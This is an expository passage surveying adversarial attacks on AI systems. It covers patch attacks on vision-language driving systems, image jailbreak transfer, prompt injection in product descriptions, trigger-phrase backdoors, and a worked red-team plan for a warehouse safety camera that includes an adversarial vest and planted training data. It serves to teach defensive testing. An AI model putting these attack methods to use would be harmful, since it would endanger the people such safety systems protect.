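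*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, March 2026) describes another mixed case. It reports tests of three driving systems in a simulator, with patches on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard. The patches started as random noise. A search program made small variations and moved towards those that brought the system's answer closer to a chosen sentence, for example that the road was clear and the driver should accelerate. The search took about 6,000 queries per patch and needed no access to the system's weights.

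The systems recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without an attack. The patches carried no command, and similar patches work on driving planners that use no language, so they count as evasion under the test. However, some of the unsafe recommendations seem to occur after the system has detected the danger. At the pedestrian crossing, one system, LeapVAD, mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of attacked frames but recommended the unsafe action in 68.4%. If both figures cover the same frames, it did both in at least 16.6% of them. The share in which it detected the pedestrian and still recommended the unsafe action could be smaller, because the keyword search used to count mentions might have included phrases like "no pedestrian".

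In a shop whose recommender is a language model, a product description could contain an instruction to recommend the product. This would be prompt injection, much like the sentence in the CV, and a recommender that only counts which products are viewed together would ignore it. A seller could also fill the description with false praise or popular search terms, which might raise the product's position in an ordinary keyword search as well as in the language model's list. A sentence such as "experts always choose this kettle first" falls somewhere between a false claim and an instruction. Here the answer to the test is a matter of degree, which the shop could measure by running the same descriptions through both kinds of recommender. An injected instruction that moves a product up the list is also ranking manipulation, since that term describes what the attacker achieves rather than how.

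The test works worst for backdoors in language models. Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which doesn't require the model to follow instructions. A backdoor that made a chatbot answer requests it normally refuses, however, would make no sense on a system that takes no requests. The test would therefore put the two backdoors in different classes, even though an attacker plants both in the training data and a defender would look for both there. Neither trigger is an instruction, because nobody could tell from reading it what the model will do. It is more useful to classify attacks on training by when the attacker acts than by what the finished model can do.

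### Whether image attacks transfer between vision-language models

In many vision-language models, an image encoder turns the picture into features, an adapter converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Because adversarial examples transfer between image classifiers and text jailbreaks transfer between language models, researchers expected image jailbreaks to transfer between vision-language models too.

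*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 models. An image optimised against one model always jailbroke that model but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still did not transfer to a ninth.

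The exceptions were nearly identical models. When two models started from the same weights and trained on overlapping data, an image made for one raised the other's harmfulness score from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% for the model attacked directly. Images optimised against eight models closely related to the target usually transferred well, but an outsider rarely has that many close variants of a commercial model.

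*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Two networks can give the same answer to every input while storing information differently. Suppose one network summarises a picture as (3, 1) and applies the weights (1, −1), for a score of 3 − 1 = 2. Another stores the same numbers in reverse order, as (1, 3), with the weights (−1, 1), and also gets 2. Any change to the picture affects both scores equally. But adding 2 to the first stored number in each network raises the first network's score to 4 and lowers the second's to 0.

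With more numbers, an attack on the stored values becomes even less likely to transfer. If the second network's representation is a random rotation of the first's, the average size of the effect on it, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is about

√(2 ÷ (πH)),

where H is the number of stored values. For H = 4,096 this is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to help the target as to harm it.

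Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts on the language model much as a change to its stored values would, because each adapter converts pictures in its own way. Text, by contrast, reaches every model in the same form. In their experiments, jailbreak texts optimised against two vision-language models worked up to 100% of the time on some of the other 14 models and never on others. Image attacks also transferred when they skipped the adapter and optimised its output directly, which supports their account. They did not test models that process pictures and text together from the start, without an adapter.

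Image jailbreaks do sometimes transfer between models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an image jailbreak succeeded 32% of the time on average across three commercial models, compared with 20% for the same requests without an attack.

Attacks that change a model's description of a picture transfer much better. With a budget of 16/255, Jia and colleagues made six commercial models describe the chosen target picture in 75.0% of cases on average. In August 2026 they succeeded in 66.7% of cases on five newer models, with rates from 55.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. They matched the features of the altered picture to those of the target on five surrogate models at once, and varied brightness and colour during the search so that the result would depend less on any one surrogate.

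Another language model, GPT-4o, compared the attacked model's descriptions of the altered picture and of the target, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a success. That threshold may count some loose matches, but chance agreement explains very little of the result, because the weakest older attack in the same comparison succeeded only 0.1% of the time.

These findings are consistent with the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues reported. Image encoders trained on similar pictures probably represent cats in similar ways, so a change that imitates a cat can fool many of them. A jailbreak has to do more, because it must push the language model towards answers it was trained to refuse, and the adapters seem to disrupt this. A company that uses a vision-language model to check product photographs should therefore worry more about a wrong description than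 about an image jailbreak from a stranger.

### What carried over from ten years of image defences

Jia and colleagues also tried six ways of cleaning a picture before a model sees it, including file compression and smoothing. In a smaller test, these lowered the attack's average success rate from 85.5% to 68.8%. The attack was not designed to get past the cleaning, so an attacker who adapted to it would probably do better. Researchers who defended image classifiers were slow to account for adaptive attackers. In 2020 Carlini found that new defences often still masked the gradient, although the defenders had argued at length that they did not. Attackers were still breaking published defences two years later, but Carlini (2022) thought researchers had become very good at testing defences when they tried hard.

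Some of that knowledge transferred directly. Fernandez and colleagues optimised their patches over random shifts and changes of brightness, as Athalye's group had done for printed objects. The warning about weak tests also applies to language models, but researchers have not always heeded it. Rando and colleagues cite several language-model defences whose first evaluations overestimated their strength. Other defences look for signs of harmful behaviour in a model's inner activity. Similar detectors for adversarial images looked promising until attackers adapted to them.

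The standard test for image defences did not carry over to language models. According to the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, there is basically one way to make adversarial examples, gradient descent, so a tester knows what to try against a new image defence. Gradient descent is harder to use on text because words can't be changed by small amounts, as a pixel's colour values can. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token text has about 10⁹⁴ possible versions. A CIFAR-10 photograph has far more within the usual limit on pixel changes, but its loss changes fairly smoothly from one version to the next, so the gradient can guide the search.

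### Whether the problems have become harder

Rando and colleagues conclude from such differences that adversarial problems are now harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. Some of their premises are stronger than others.

Rando and colleagues begin with the attacker's goal. Whether an image has been mislabelled is a matter of fact, but whether a language model's output is harmful depends on judgement and context. One objection is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the input. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, so even "never explain this" is hard to define. Their premise that the goal is hard to define holds for jailbreaks but is much weaker for prompt injection, where they accept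 that the attacker's goal is often clear and success can be measured directly.

Rando and colleagues also point out that attackers no longer have a budget. Malware researchers face a similar problem and deal with it by listing the kinds of change an attacker can make. Defenders of current research can argue that the budget was always artificial and that the field has finally turned to real attackers. Rando and colleagues accept that the old budget was a simplification, but they value it because it let researchers compare defences. They would like similarly narrow problems for language models, such as jailbreaks that can change only a limited part of a text. The risk, which critics also see in the 8/255 budget, is that years of work might go into an attack nobody uses.

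A related premise is that training data no longer has clear boundaries, since a model may learn a novel's plot from reviews without processing the book. This makes it hard to tell whether a text was in the training data or whether a developer has removed its influence. The problem matters less for prompt attacks, which act on the finished model. Even for poisoning, Souly and colleagues could control exactly which documents they added, but only by training models much smaller than the leading ones.

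The premise about solving these problems is that automatic search finds weaker attacks than people do, so defenders can't generate the worst case and train against it. The evidence for this dates from 2024, and the language models that can write and revise attacks have improved a lot since then. Burbano and colleagues have already used one to propose the wording of their signs. Even with better automatic attacks, defenders wouldn't know whether a search had found the worst case, but this is also true of AutoAttack.

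Rando and colleagues add that defences for language models have no principled basis, unlike certified defences for images. The best answer to this is David C's advice to restrict what the model can do. If a model that reads strangers' email has no means of sending money, no wording can make it send any, and this guarantee doesn't depend on the model. Rando and colleagues object that layers of protection around a model often make it harder to test. That applies to secret filters, but these restrictions can be public and still work. They don't prevent jailbreaks whose harm lies in the answer itself.

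Evaluation is difficult partly because language models often act as judges. Researchers can correct for a judge's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If it flags 14% of all answers, the true share p satisfies

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.14,

so p is 5%. This works only if the error rates stay the same under attack, and an attacker may find answers that fool the judge as well. A defence that filters answers with a similar model could also score almost perfectly by blocking exactly what the judge would flag. Checking a sample by hand for each new attack and defence would catch much of this, at some cost.

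The last premise is that companies change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat an experiment. Researchers can avoid this by using models with published weights, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, but they then have to show that the results apply to commercial products. The tests of road-sign readers faced the same problem.

The most direct objection to the argument is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues largely accept this but distinguish between the average attack and the worst one. If a model resists 99.9% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That is a serious weakness if one harmful answer is enough, but a much smaller one if the operator notices the failed attempts and closes the account after the first twenty.

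## How red teams test systems that do not work in language

A warehouse that buys a safety camera can ask for a red-team test to find out whether the camera would fail. It can't learn this from published experiments, because the researchers tested other systems in other places. In a red-team test, authorized testers try to make the system fail as a real adversary would, then report their findings to the people who can fix it.

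### From war games to AI

The name "red team" comes from war games that the Prussian army played in the early 19th century, with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from those games onward. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency set up red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired similar groups, often called tiger teams, to test their own security.

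Microsoft established its AI Red Team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) reports that the team at first looked mainly for ordinary software flaws and tried evasion attacks on classical machine-learning models. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a 2020 Microsoft exercise against an internal model that decided which requests for cloud computing resources to approve. Without touching the model's code, the testers sent it enough queries to train a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled badly, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

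The team's work then shifted mostly to chatbots. By October 2024 it had tested over 100 generative AI products in more than 80 operations. Much of what it learned about planning a test applies equally well to vision systems.

### Choosing the harm and mapping the data path

In a hypothetical warehouse, a robotic arm lifts boxes from a conveyor belt onto pallets. A camera above the arm sends ten pictures a second to a computer, which runs an object detector to find people. If the detector finds a person inside a yellow line on the floor in three pictures in a row, the computer stops the arm. Every three months, the camera's supplier retrains the detector on pictures from all its customers, in which contractors have drawn boxes around the people.

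Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the damage a failure could do and working backwards to the attacks that might cause it, since a team that starts from its favourite attacks may find only weaknesses that don't matter. They suggest asking what the system can do and where its owner uses it. If the same detector counted visitors in a museum, missing someone would make the count wrong, but in the warehouse the arm could hit that person. The team therefore decides to test whether the arm can keep moving while a person is inside the line. It notes a lesser harm, false alarms that halt the arm and delay deliveries, and leaves that for later.

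Microsoft's team plays both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. At the warehouse, the two are hard to separate because the most likely attacker is also the most likely victim: a worker who earns a bonus for each pallet and wants to cross the line without stopping the arm.

Next the team follows the data from the pictures used in training to the arm's motor. NVIDIA, whose AI red team combines security specialists with data scientists, divides the life of a machine-learning system into phases for this purpose, from the first discussions to its retirement. It warns that an attacker who compromises one phase can probably affect the others. A shortened map of the warehouse system might look like this:

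| Phase | What happens | How somebody could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Customers' cameras record people at work | A worker repeatedly walks past in chosen clothing |
| Data processing | Contractors draw boxes around people | A contractor leaves some people unmarked |
| Training and evaluation | The supplier retrains and tests the detector | An intruder replaces the model file |
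| Deployment | The warehouse computer downloads the new model | An intruder sends it a different one |
| Daily use | The detector examines live pictures | A worker wears a pattern or dazzles the camera |
| Stopping the arm | The computer sends a signal along a cable | Somebody unplugs the cable |

The last row needs no knowledge of AI and may be the most important. If the arm stops when it loses the computer's signal, unplugging the cable causes a delay. If the arm keeps going, unplugging the cable is a simpler way to defeat the system than using any pattern.

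### Writing the threat model

Microsoft describes each attack by the system under test, the actor the team imitates, the actor's methods, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. At the warehouse, the system includes both the detector and the arm. The actor is the worker in a hurry, and the impact is a moving arm near a person. The team will know the weakness only after the test.

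Defining the actor takes the most work. The worker can wear or carry anything that colleagues wouldn't find strange, but has no access to the computer, doesn't know the detector's weights, and learns only whether the arm stops. Each failed attempt halts the line in front of witnesses, so a few dozen attempts over several months is a realistic limit.

The team asks the supplier for the weights because it has two weeks, whereas the worker has months, and because a search with full access gives a better idea of the worst case. The team will have to make clear in its report which results depend on that access.

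The team can look for methods in ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One entry, reproduced by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, covers physical equipment. It lists adversarial patterns on stickers or T-shirts, disguises, decoys, and laser pointers and light bulbs that disrupt the sensor. The team adds the laser pointers and light bulbs to its plan, although a bright lamp attacks the camera more than the model.

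A second threat model covers a dishonest contractor, who never visits the warehouse but can leave people unmarked in the training pictures.

Before anyone touches the equipment, both sides sign rules of engagement, as software red teams have done for decades. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) complain in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams often lack such rules. They matter more than usual here because a successful attack could injure a tester. No one may cross the yellow line while the arm has power. A mannequin on a remote-controlled trolley takes the person's place, and a staff member stands beside the emergency stop button. The rules also set the dates, list whom the team must call if something goes wrong, and forbid the team to touch the supplier's real training data.

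### Attacking the model

The team tries simple attacks first. It runs the detector on recordings of people crouching, carrying large boxes, wearing hoods or standing half behind a pallet. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic methods often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better, and that real adversaries are more likely to try them. If the detector misses a worker carrying a wide box, the warehouse should know that before the team spends a week developing gradient-based attacks.

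Then the team searches for a pattern to print on a safety vest. It uses the method researchers developed for road signs, which averages over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. Suppose the best pattern makes the detector miss the wearer in 80% of pictures.

To imitate the contractor without changing the real detector, the team trains two copies of it on the team's own computers. Both copies learn from ordinary pictures, but the second also learns from 300 pictures of people with orange armbands, left unmarked as if nobody were there. The team then shows both copies new pictures of people with and without armbands. If only the second copy misses people, and only when they wear an armband, the unmarked pictures have planted a backdoor. The team repeats the experiment with 30 and 100 unmarked pictures to find out how few a contractor would need.

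### Attacking the whole system

The 80% figure is a result for the model alone. The warehouse can't tell from it how often the arm would keep moving, because the arm responds to a series of pictures.

A person takes about four seconds to cross the area inside the line, and the camera takes 40 pictures in that time. If the pattern hides the wearer in 80% of pictures, and the outcome in each picture is independent of the others, the result depends heavily on how many detections in a row the computer requires before it stops the arm:

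| Detections in a row needed to stop the arm | Crossings in which the arm keeps moving |
|---|---|
| One | 0.01% |
| Two | 25% |
| Three | 78% |

The vest works more than three times out of four under the warehouse's actual rule, but it would be almost useless under a one-detection rule. By contrast, spatial memorisation in cars' sign readers made signs harder to hide, because a single detection was enough to defeat the attempt.

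The three-detection rule is a sensible way to limit false alarms. The detector examines ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly reports a person in one picture in 10,000, stopping the arm after a single detection would halt it three or four times an hour with nobody there. Whoever wrote the rule probably treated missed detections as rare and random, but an attacker makes them common.

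Neighbouring pictures look alike, so the true figures will differ from these, and the team has to measure them. It prints the vest, puts it on the mannequin and sends the trolley across the line with the arm's power off, recording whether the stop signal arrives in time. It repeats this in morning light and under lamps. It also dazzles the camera, covers part of the lens with tape, unplugs the cable and checks whether the computer still has its factory password. Sinha and colleagues point out that attackers don't care whether a weakness belongs to the AI or to the software around it. Testing only the model would have missed the three-detection rule and the cable.

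### Scoring the results

In this test an attack succeeds if the trolley crosses and no stop signal arrives in time. Suppose the team records these results:

| Condition | Crossings | Attack successes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vest | 30 | 0 |
| Vest with a random pattern | 30 | 2 |
| Vest with the computed pattern | 30 | 19 |
| Plain vest, lamp pointed at the camera | 30 | 0 |

The first two rows are controls for checking whether the computed pattern itself confuses the detector or any busy vest would. The 19 successes against two leave little doubt that the computed pattern was responsible.

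It is tempting to conclude from the last row that the lamp doesn't work. But 30 failures in a row can easily happen by luck if the attack works now and then. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no successes in 30 is (1 − p)³⁰. The largest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

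The lamp could therefore work up to about 9.5% of the time. The plain vest also scored zero out of 30, so walking in wearing only the vest could go undetected at up to the same rate. If workers cross the line 20 times a day, 9.5% would mean nearly two undetected crossings daily.

For larger numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer. The team would need 299 crossings without a success to bring the limit below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. At three minutes each, 2,995 crossings would take about 150 hours. Teams therefore tend to run large numbers of trials in simulation and use physical trials to check whether the simulation is accurate.

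The calculation also requires independent trials, and 30 crossings on one sunny afternoon with one mannequin are hardly independent. Suppose the team made ten crossings in each of three kinds of light, and the light alone decided whether the lamp worked. The team would have only three independent trials, and the limit would rise from 9.5% to 63%. Varying the mannequin, its speed, the route and the time of day is more useful than adding repetitions. Even then, the limit applies only to this lamp used in this way, not to a better attack that nobody tried.

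If the warehouse is choosing between several detectors, a single success rate may not be enough. Scionis and colleagues score image classifiers over a range of attack sizes, and their method would suit detectors too. They find the smallest change that fools each model on each test picture, then build an imaginary best model that is as hard to fool on every picture as the toughest real model. Suppose that on three recorded crossings, detector A misses the person once a patch is 10, 30 and 50 centimetres wide, and detector B does so at 20, 20 and 60. The imaginary model would miss the person at 20, 30 and 60. Each detector's score, the Defense Optimality Index, depends on how close its curve of robustness against attack size comes to that of the imaginary model, and B comes closer. The index only compares the detectors with one another, so B could score higher and still be too easily fooled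 to use beside a robotic arm.

### Reporting and retesting

At Microsoft, the red team only finds the problems, and the product's developers work out the repairs. The warehouse team's report should let the developers repeat each attack, so it lists the materials, the lighting, the number of crossings, and which attacks needed the detector's weights. It also ranks the findings, with the vest first because its wearer could die. The factory-set password also ranks high, and the warehouse can change it in a minute.

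The vest is harder to deal with. A programmer can usually fix a conventional software flaw by changing a few lines, but Sinha and colleagues describe many weaknesses of AI models, including adversarial examples, as unpatchable. They advise teams to report such a problem as a class of weakness, with each working attack as one instance, and to recommend protection that doesn't depend on the model. The warehouse could use a light curtain, a row of infrared beams that stops the arm when anything breaks a beam, whatever the worker is wearing.

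Other customers use the same detector, so the team has to tell the supplier as well as the warehouse, and it shouldn't publish the pattern. Sinha and colleagues expect disclosure will often take longer for AI than for ordinary software, because more organisations have to coordinate and there may be no fix.

Suppose the supplier adds pictures of the patterned vest to the training data and sends a new version. The old vest now fails to fool the detector in all 30 crossings. This shows only that the detector has learned to recognise one vest. The team has to search again for an attack that works on the new version, using what it knows about the supplier's changes. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces the need for such adaptive attacks back to 2017, when Carlini and Wagner used them to evade ten methods for detecting adversarial images.

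The retest also covers ordinary performance. Majumdar and colleagues want teams to check that a repair has caused no new problems. For example, a detector that has learned to find people in busy patterns might start mistaking stacks of printed boxes for people. Since the supplier retrains every three months, the warehouse needs at least a short version of the test four times a year.

### What changes from testing a chatbot

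When the camera team attacks the model, it mostly runs computations rather than writing prompts as a chatbot tester would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) says that the best attacks in ordinary computer security come from human ingenuity, except where finding one amounts to a simple search, as in guessing passwords. Attacks on image models turned out to be another exception. Numerical methods that take little compute, such as projected gradient descent, break these models' defences far more effectively than people can. A team with nobody who can run such a search may pass a detector that a competent attacker would defeat within an hour. This is consistent with Microsoft's advice to try simple methods first, because few of the people who walk past the camera will be competent attackers.

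Physical trials are slow. A program can send a chatbot a thousand prompts in the time it takes someone to reset the equipment and wait for the right light. The team can run only a few of these trials, so it has to decide in advance which conditions matter most.

Testing the effect of planted training data requires a red team to train models as well as query them. This is manageable for a detector that takes a day to train, but a team testing a very large model may have to train smaller versions and argue that the results also apply to the full-size model.

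Red teams need simulated users to test recommenders and social platforms. A team with the platform's cooperation can copy the recommender, create a few hundred artificial accounts that behave like customers, add some that behave like a shilling campaign, and compare the resulting recommendations. Outsiders don't have this copy, so the NATO centre buys fake likes on the live platforms. A team testing the warehouse can also simulate people by sending computer-generated workers of different heights and builds through a 3D model of the building.

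Finally, the team can define failure by its outcome, so nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful. The team still has to choose that outcome carefully. A program that only checks for a signal will record a success for the defence even if the signal arrives after the arm has reached the mannequin.

### Attack libraries and MITRE ATLAS

Few teams write their attacks from scratch. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library, includes evasion, poisoning and model extraction attacks, as well as inference attacks, which reveal information about the training data. For image classifiers, teams can also use AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as RobustBench's standard tool.

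The toolbox grew with money from GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. GARD also produced Armory, which runs defences through repeatable scenarios. According to DARPA (2021), users can alter these scenarios to see whether a defence still holds. DARPA also lists APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real scenes, among the programme's products. The programme was due to wind down in the 2024 fiscal year, and DefenseScoop (2024) reports that some of its tools went to the Pentagon's AI office.

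ATLAS gives testers and defenders a shared set of names for attacks. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of methods for breaking into computer networks. It arranged ATLAS by tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (the ways of achieving them). CyberDefenders counts 14 of the 16 tactics in the May 2026 release as coming from ATT&CK. The other two cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a surrogate.

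The MITRE ATLAS catalogue grew from 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) to about 101 techniques and 57 case studies by May 2026. Much of the new material concerns language models and the agents built on them. The first scenarios for imitating attackers step by step included prompt injection against companies' chatbots, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026).

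Each technique now has a maturity level. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research. The next level requires a demonstration on a realistic system, and the highest requires use by a real attacker. The levels would help the warehouse team decide what to try first, but the team shouldn't use them to rule out any technique, since a worker who defeats a safety camera is unlikely to report it to MITRE.

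### Face-recognition tests and European law

Face recognition has a more established kind of test. A presentation attack is an attempt to fool a biometric sensor by showing it an object such as a printed photograph, a video on a phone or a silicone mask. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose current edition dates from 2023, sets out how laboratories should test defences against these attacks and report the results. Laboratories must report the share of attacks that the defence accepts as genuine, separately for each kind of object, and the share of genuine users that it treats as attackers.

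Separate figures matter because a combined figure can understate the risk. Suppose a phone accepts none of 100 printed photographs, one of 100 videos and 14 of 100 masks. The combined rate is 5%, but an attacker who knows about the masks will use one and get in 14% of the time. The warehouse team has the same reason to report the lamp and the vest separately.

The standard also has one measure for attacks that fool the defence and another for attacks that defeat the whole product. A crude mask might pass as a living face and still not look enough like the phone's owner to unlock it. However, the standard sets no pass mark, so a buyer who reads that a product was "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" still has to ask what the error rates were and which objects the laboratory used.

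Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will soon require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This must include measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify how to test this protection, and it gives no perturbation budget, number of trials or acceptable success rate. Technical standards are supposed to supply the details.

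The Act's duties for high-risk systems were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. The warehouse's lawyers would have to work out whether the camera belongs to either group. Either way, an employer has strong reasons to test a robotic arm's safety system before those dates.

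### AI agents as testers

Each retest needs a new attack, which AI agents might be able to design. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well such agents can break published defences against adversarial images.

In the first version of the benchmark, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 51 real defences implemented in messy research code and 24 with cleaner code from a course that teaches people to break defences. An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget (the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10), and must return altered images within that budget. The agent breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered images is less than half of accuracy on the originals.

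The final version, which the group presented in July 2025, gives these results:

| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| The strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models performed almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 did more than twice as well as the other model on real defences. A company that chose its automatic tester based on the exercises would have missed most of that difference.

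The first version also records where agents got stuck. They had to complete four stages, which were to get the defence running in a usable form, make it supply gradients, carry out a one-step attack and extend that attack to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. In 29 of its 40 failures, it never had a usable gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defences written with an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't contain. These are largely programming problems, and agents have since improved very quickly at programming.

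Even a perfect attacker may not be able to score 100%. The 2018 network by Madry and colleagues would narrowly survive this test, because its best known robust accuracy is 44.04%, just above 43.57%, which is half its accuracy on unaltered photographs. The benchmark includes a few defences of that type, and some of them may be unbreakable by its definition.

The scores are also old. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the group's public record of its agents' attempts, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it contains no 2026 results. Current agents would probably do much better. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes that every new defence should, at a minimum, have to withstand attacks by such agents. These tests would be affordable at the prices in the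 first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, which ranged from 51 cents to $3.74 per defence.

Agents do better when told which tests to run. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) had three language models audit programs that predict medical outcomes, such as whether a patient in intensive care will die. The agents had to write and run four tests: a one-step gradient attack prepared on a surrogate model, an attempt to tell whose records were in the training data, a check on whether the predicted probabilities were accurate, and a measurement of how far patients' data lay from the point where the prediction would change. The agents then combined the results into a score out of 100.

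Each model made 18 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 succeeded every time, at a total cost of $12 and $8 respectively. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, succeeded 11 times and cost $27. In five of its seven failures it stopped before writing a report, in one it submitted an empty file, and in one it got all four results right but added them up wrongly. Because there were so few attempts, Eniolade estimates that GPT-4o's true success rate could be anywhere between 39% and 80%. By the calculation used for the lamp, the two models that succeeded every time could still have a true failure rate as high as about 15%.

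The agents followed instructions that spelled out each test, so the study measures only whether they can carry out an audit that has already been planned. The models they audited were also all fairly simple, and none were deep networks.

The audit has weaknesses that even a perfect agent would reproduce. The one-step attack accounts for 35% of the total score. One program, which predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant, scored 0.004 out of 1 on that part, meaning that the attack almost completely destroyed its accuracy. It still got 57 points out of 100, because the total averages four results and it did well on two of the others. Another program got full marks for resisting the attack and 90 points in total, enough to be judged ready for use. Eniolade acknowledges that this program may have been robust, or that the surrogate may have been too poor a copy to produce a working attack.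 If its true score on that part were 0.5, its total would drop to about 73 and the verdict would become conditional. An experienced red team would try a stronger attack before accepting the full marks, but the instructions did not require one.

### Testing the system around the model

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have narrowed red-teaming from a way of questioning a whole plan to a hunt for flaws in a finished model. They would keep tests of the model but add a wider review that starts before anyone writes code and continues until the system is retired. At the warehouse, reviewers would first ask whether the arm needs a camera at all, since a fence with a locked gate might protect people better. They would also ask why the warehouse pays workers by the pallet, which gives them a reason to cross the line.

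These are good questions, but a specialist in adversarial patterns has no special ability to answer them. A review that covers everything from wages to the disposal of old equipment could also leave little time for attacks. The warehouse might do better to give the wider questions to its safety engineers and have the red team attack what the engineers decide to build.

Sinha and colleagues make a more limited proposal, to treat AI red-teaming as a branch of software red-teaming and combine the teams. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on software red teams. None of the software papers mentioned an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described an attack on conventional software or the agreements and preparations that precede a test. Published papers may be a poor guide to what companies do in private, and Microsoft's and NVIDIA's teams already combine both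 skills. But a company that hired a typical team of either kind could easily end up testing only the AI component or only the conventional software.

Some people think AI systems differ too much from other software for this to work, and want separate procedures for reporting their weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't distinguish between AI and other software. They add that engineers can build a secure system out of insecure parts by putting the right controls around them, such as the light curtain around the detector.

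The American armed forces face the same problem with higher stakes. Researchers have mostly tested attacks on military AI in simulations or under what DARPA calls "relatively pristine control", so nobody knows how dangerous these attacks would be on a battlefield. A newer DARPA programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build a model red team that can assess systems already in use. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in an interview with DARPA that nobody has a well-developed way to do this. He wants to know how an adversary might combine attacks on the AI with other attacks to cause real harm. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop techniques and tools for the programme.
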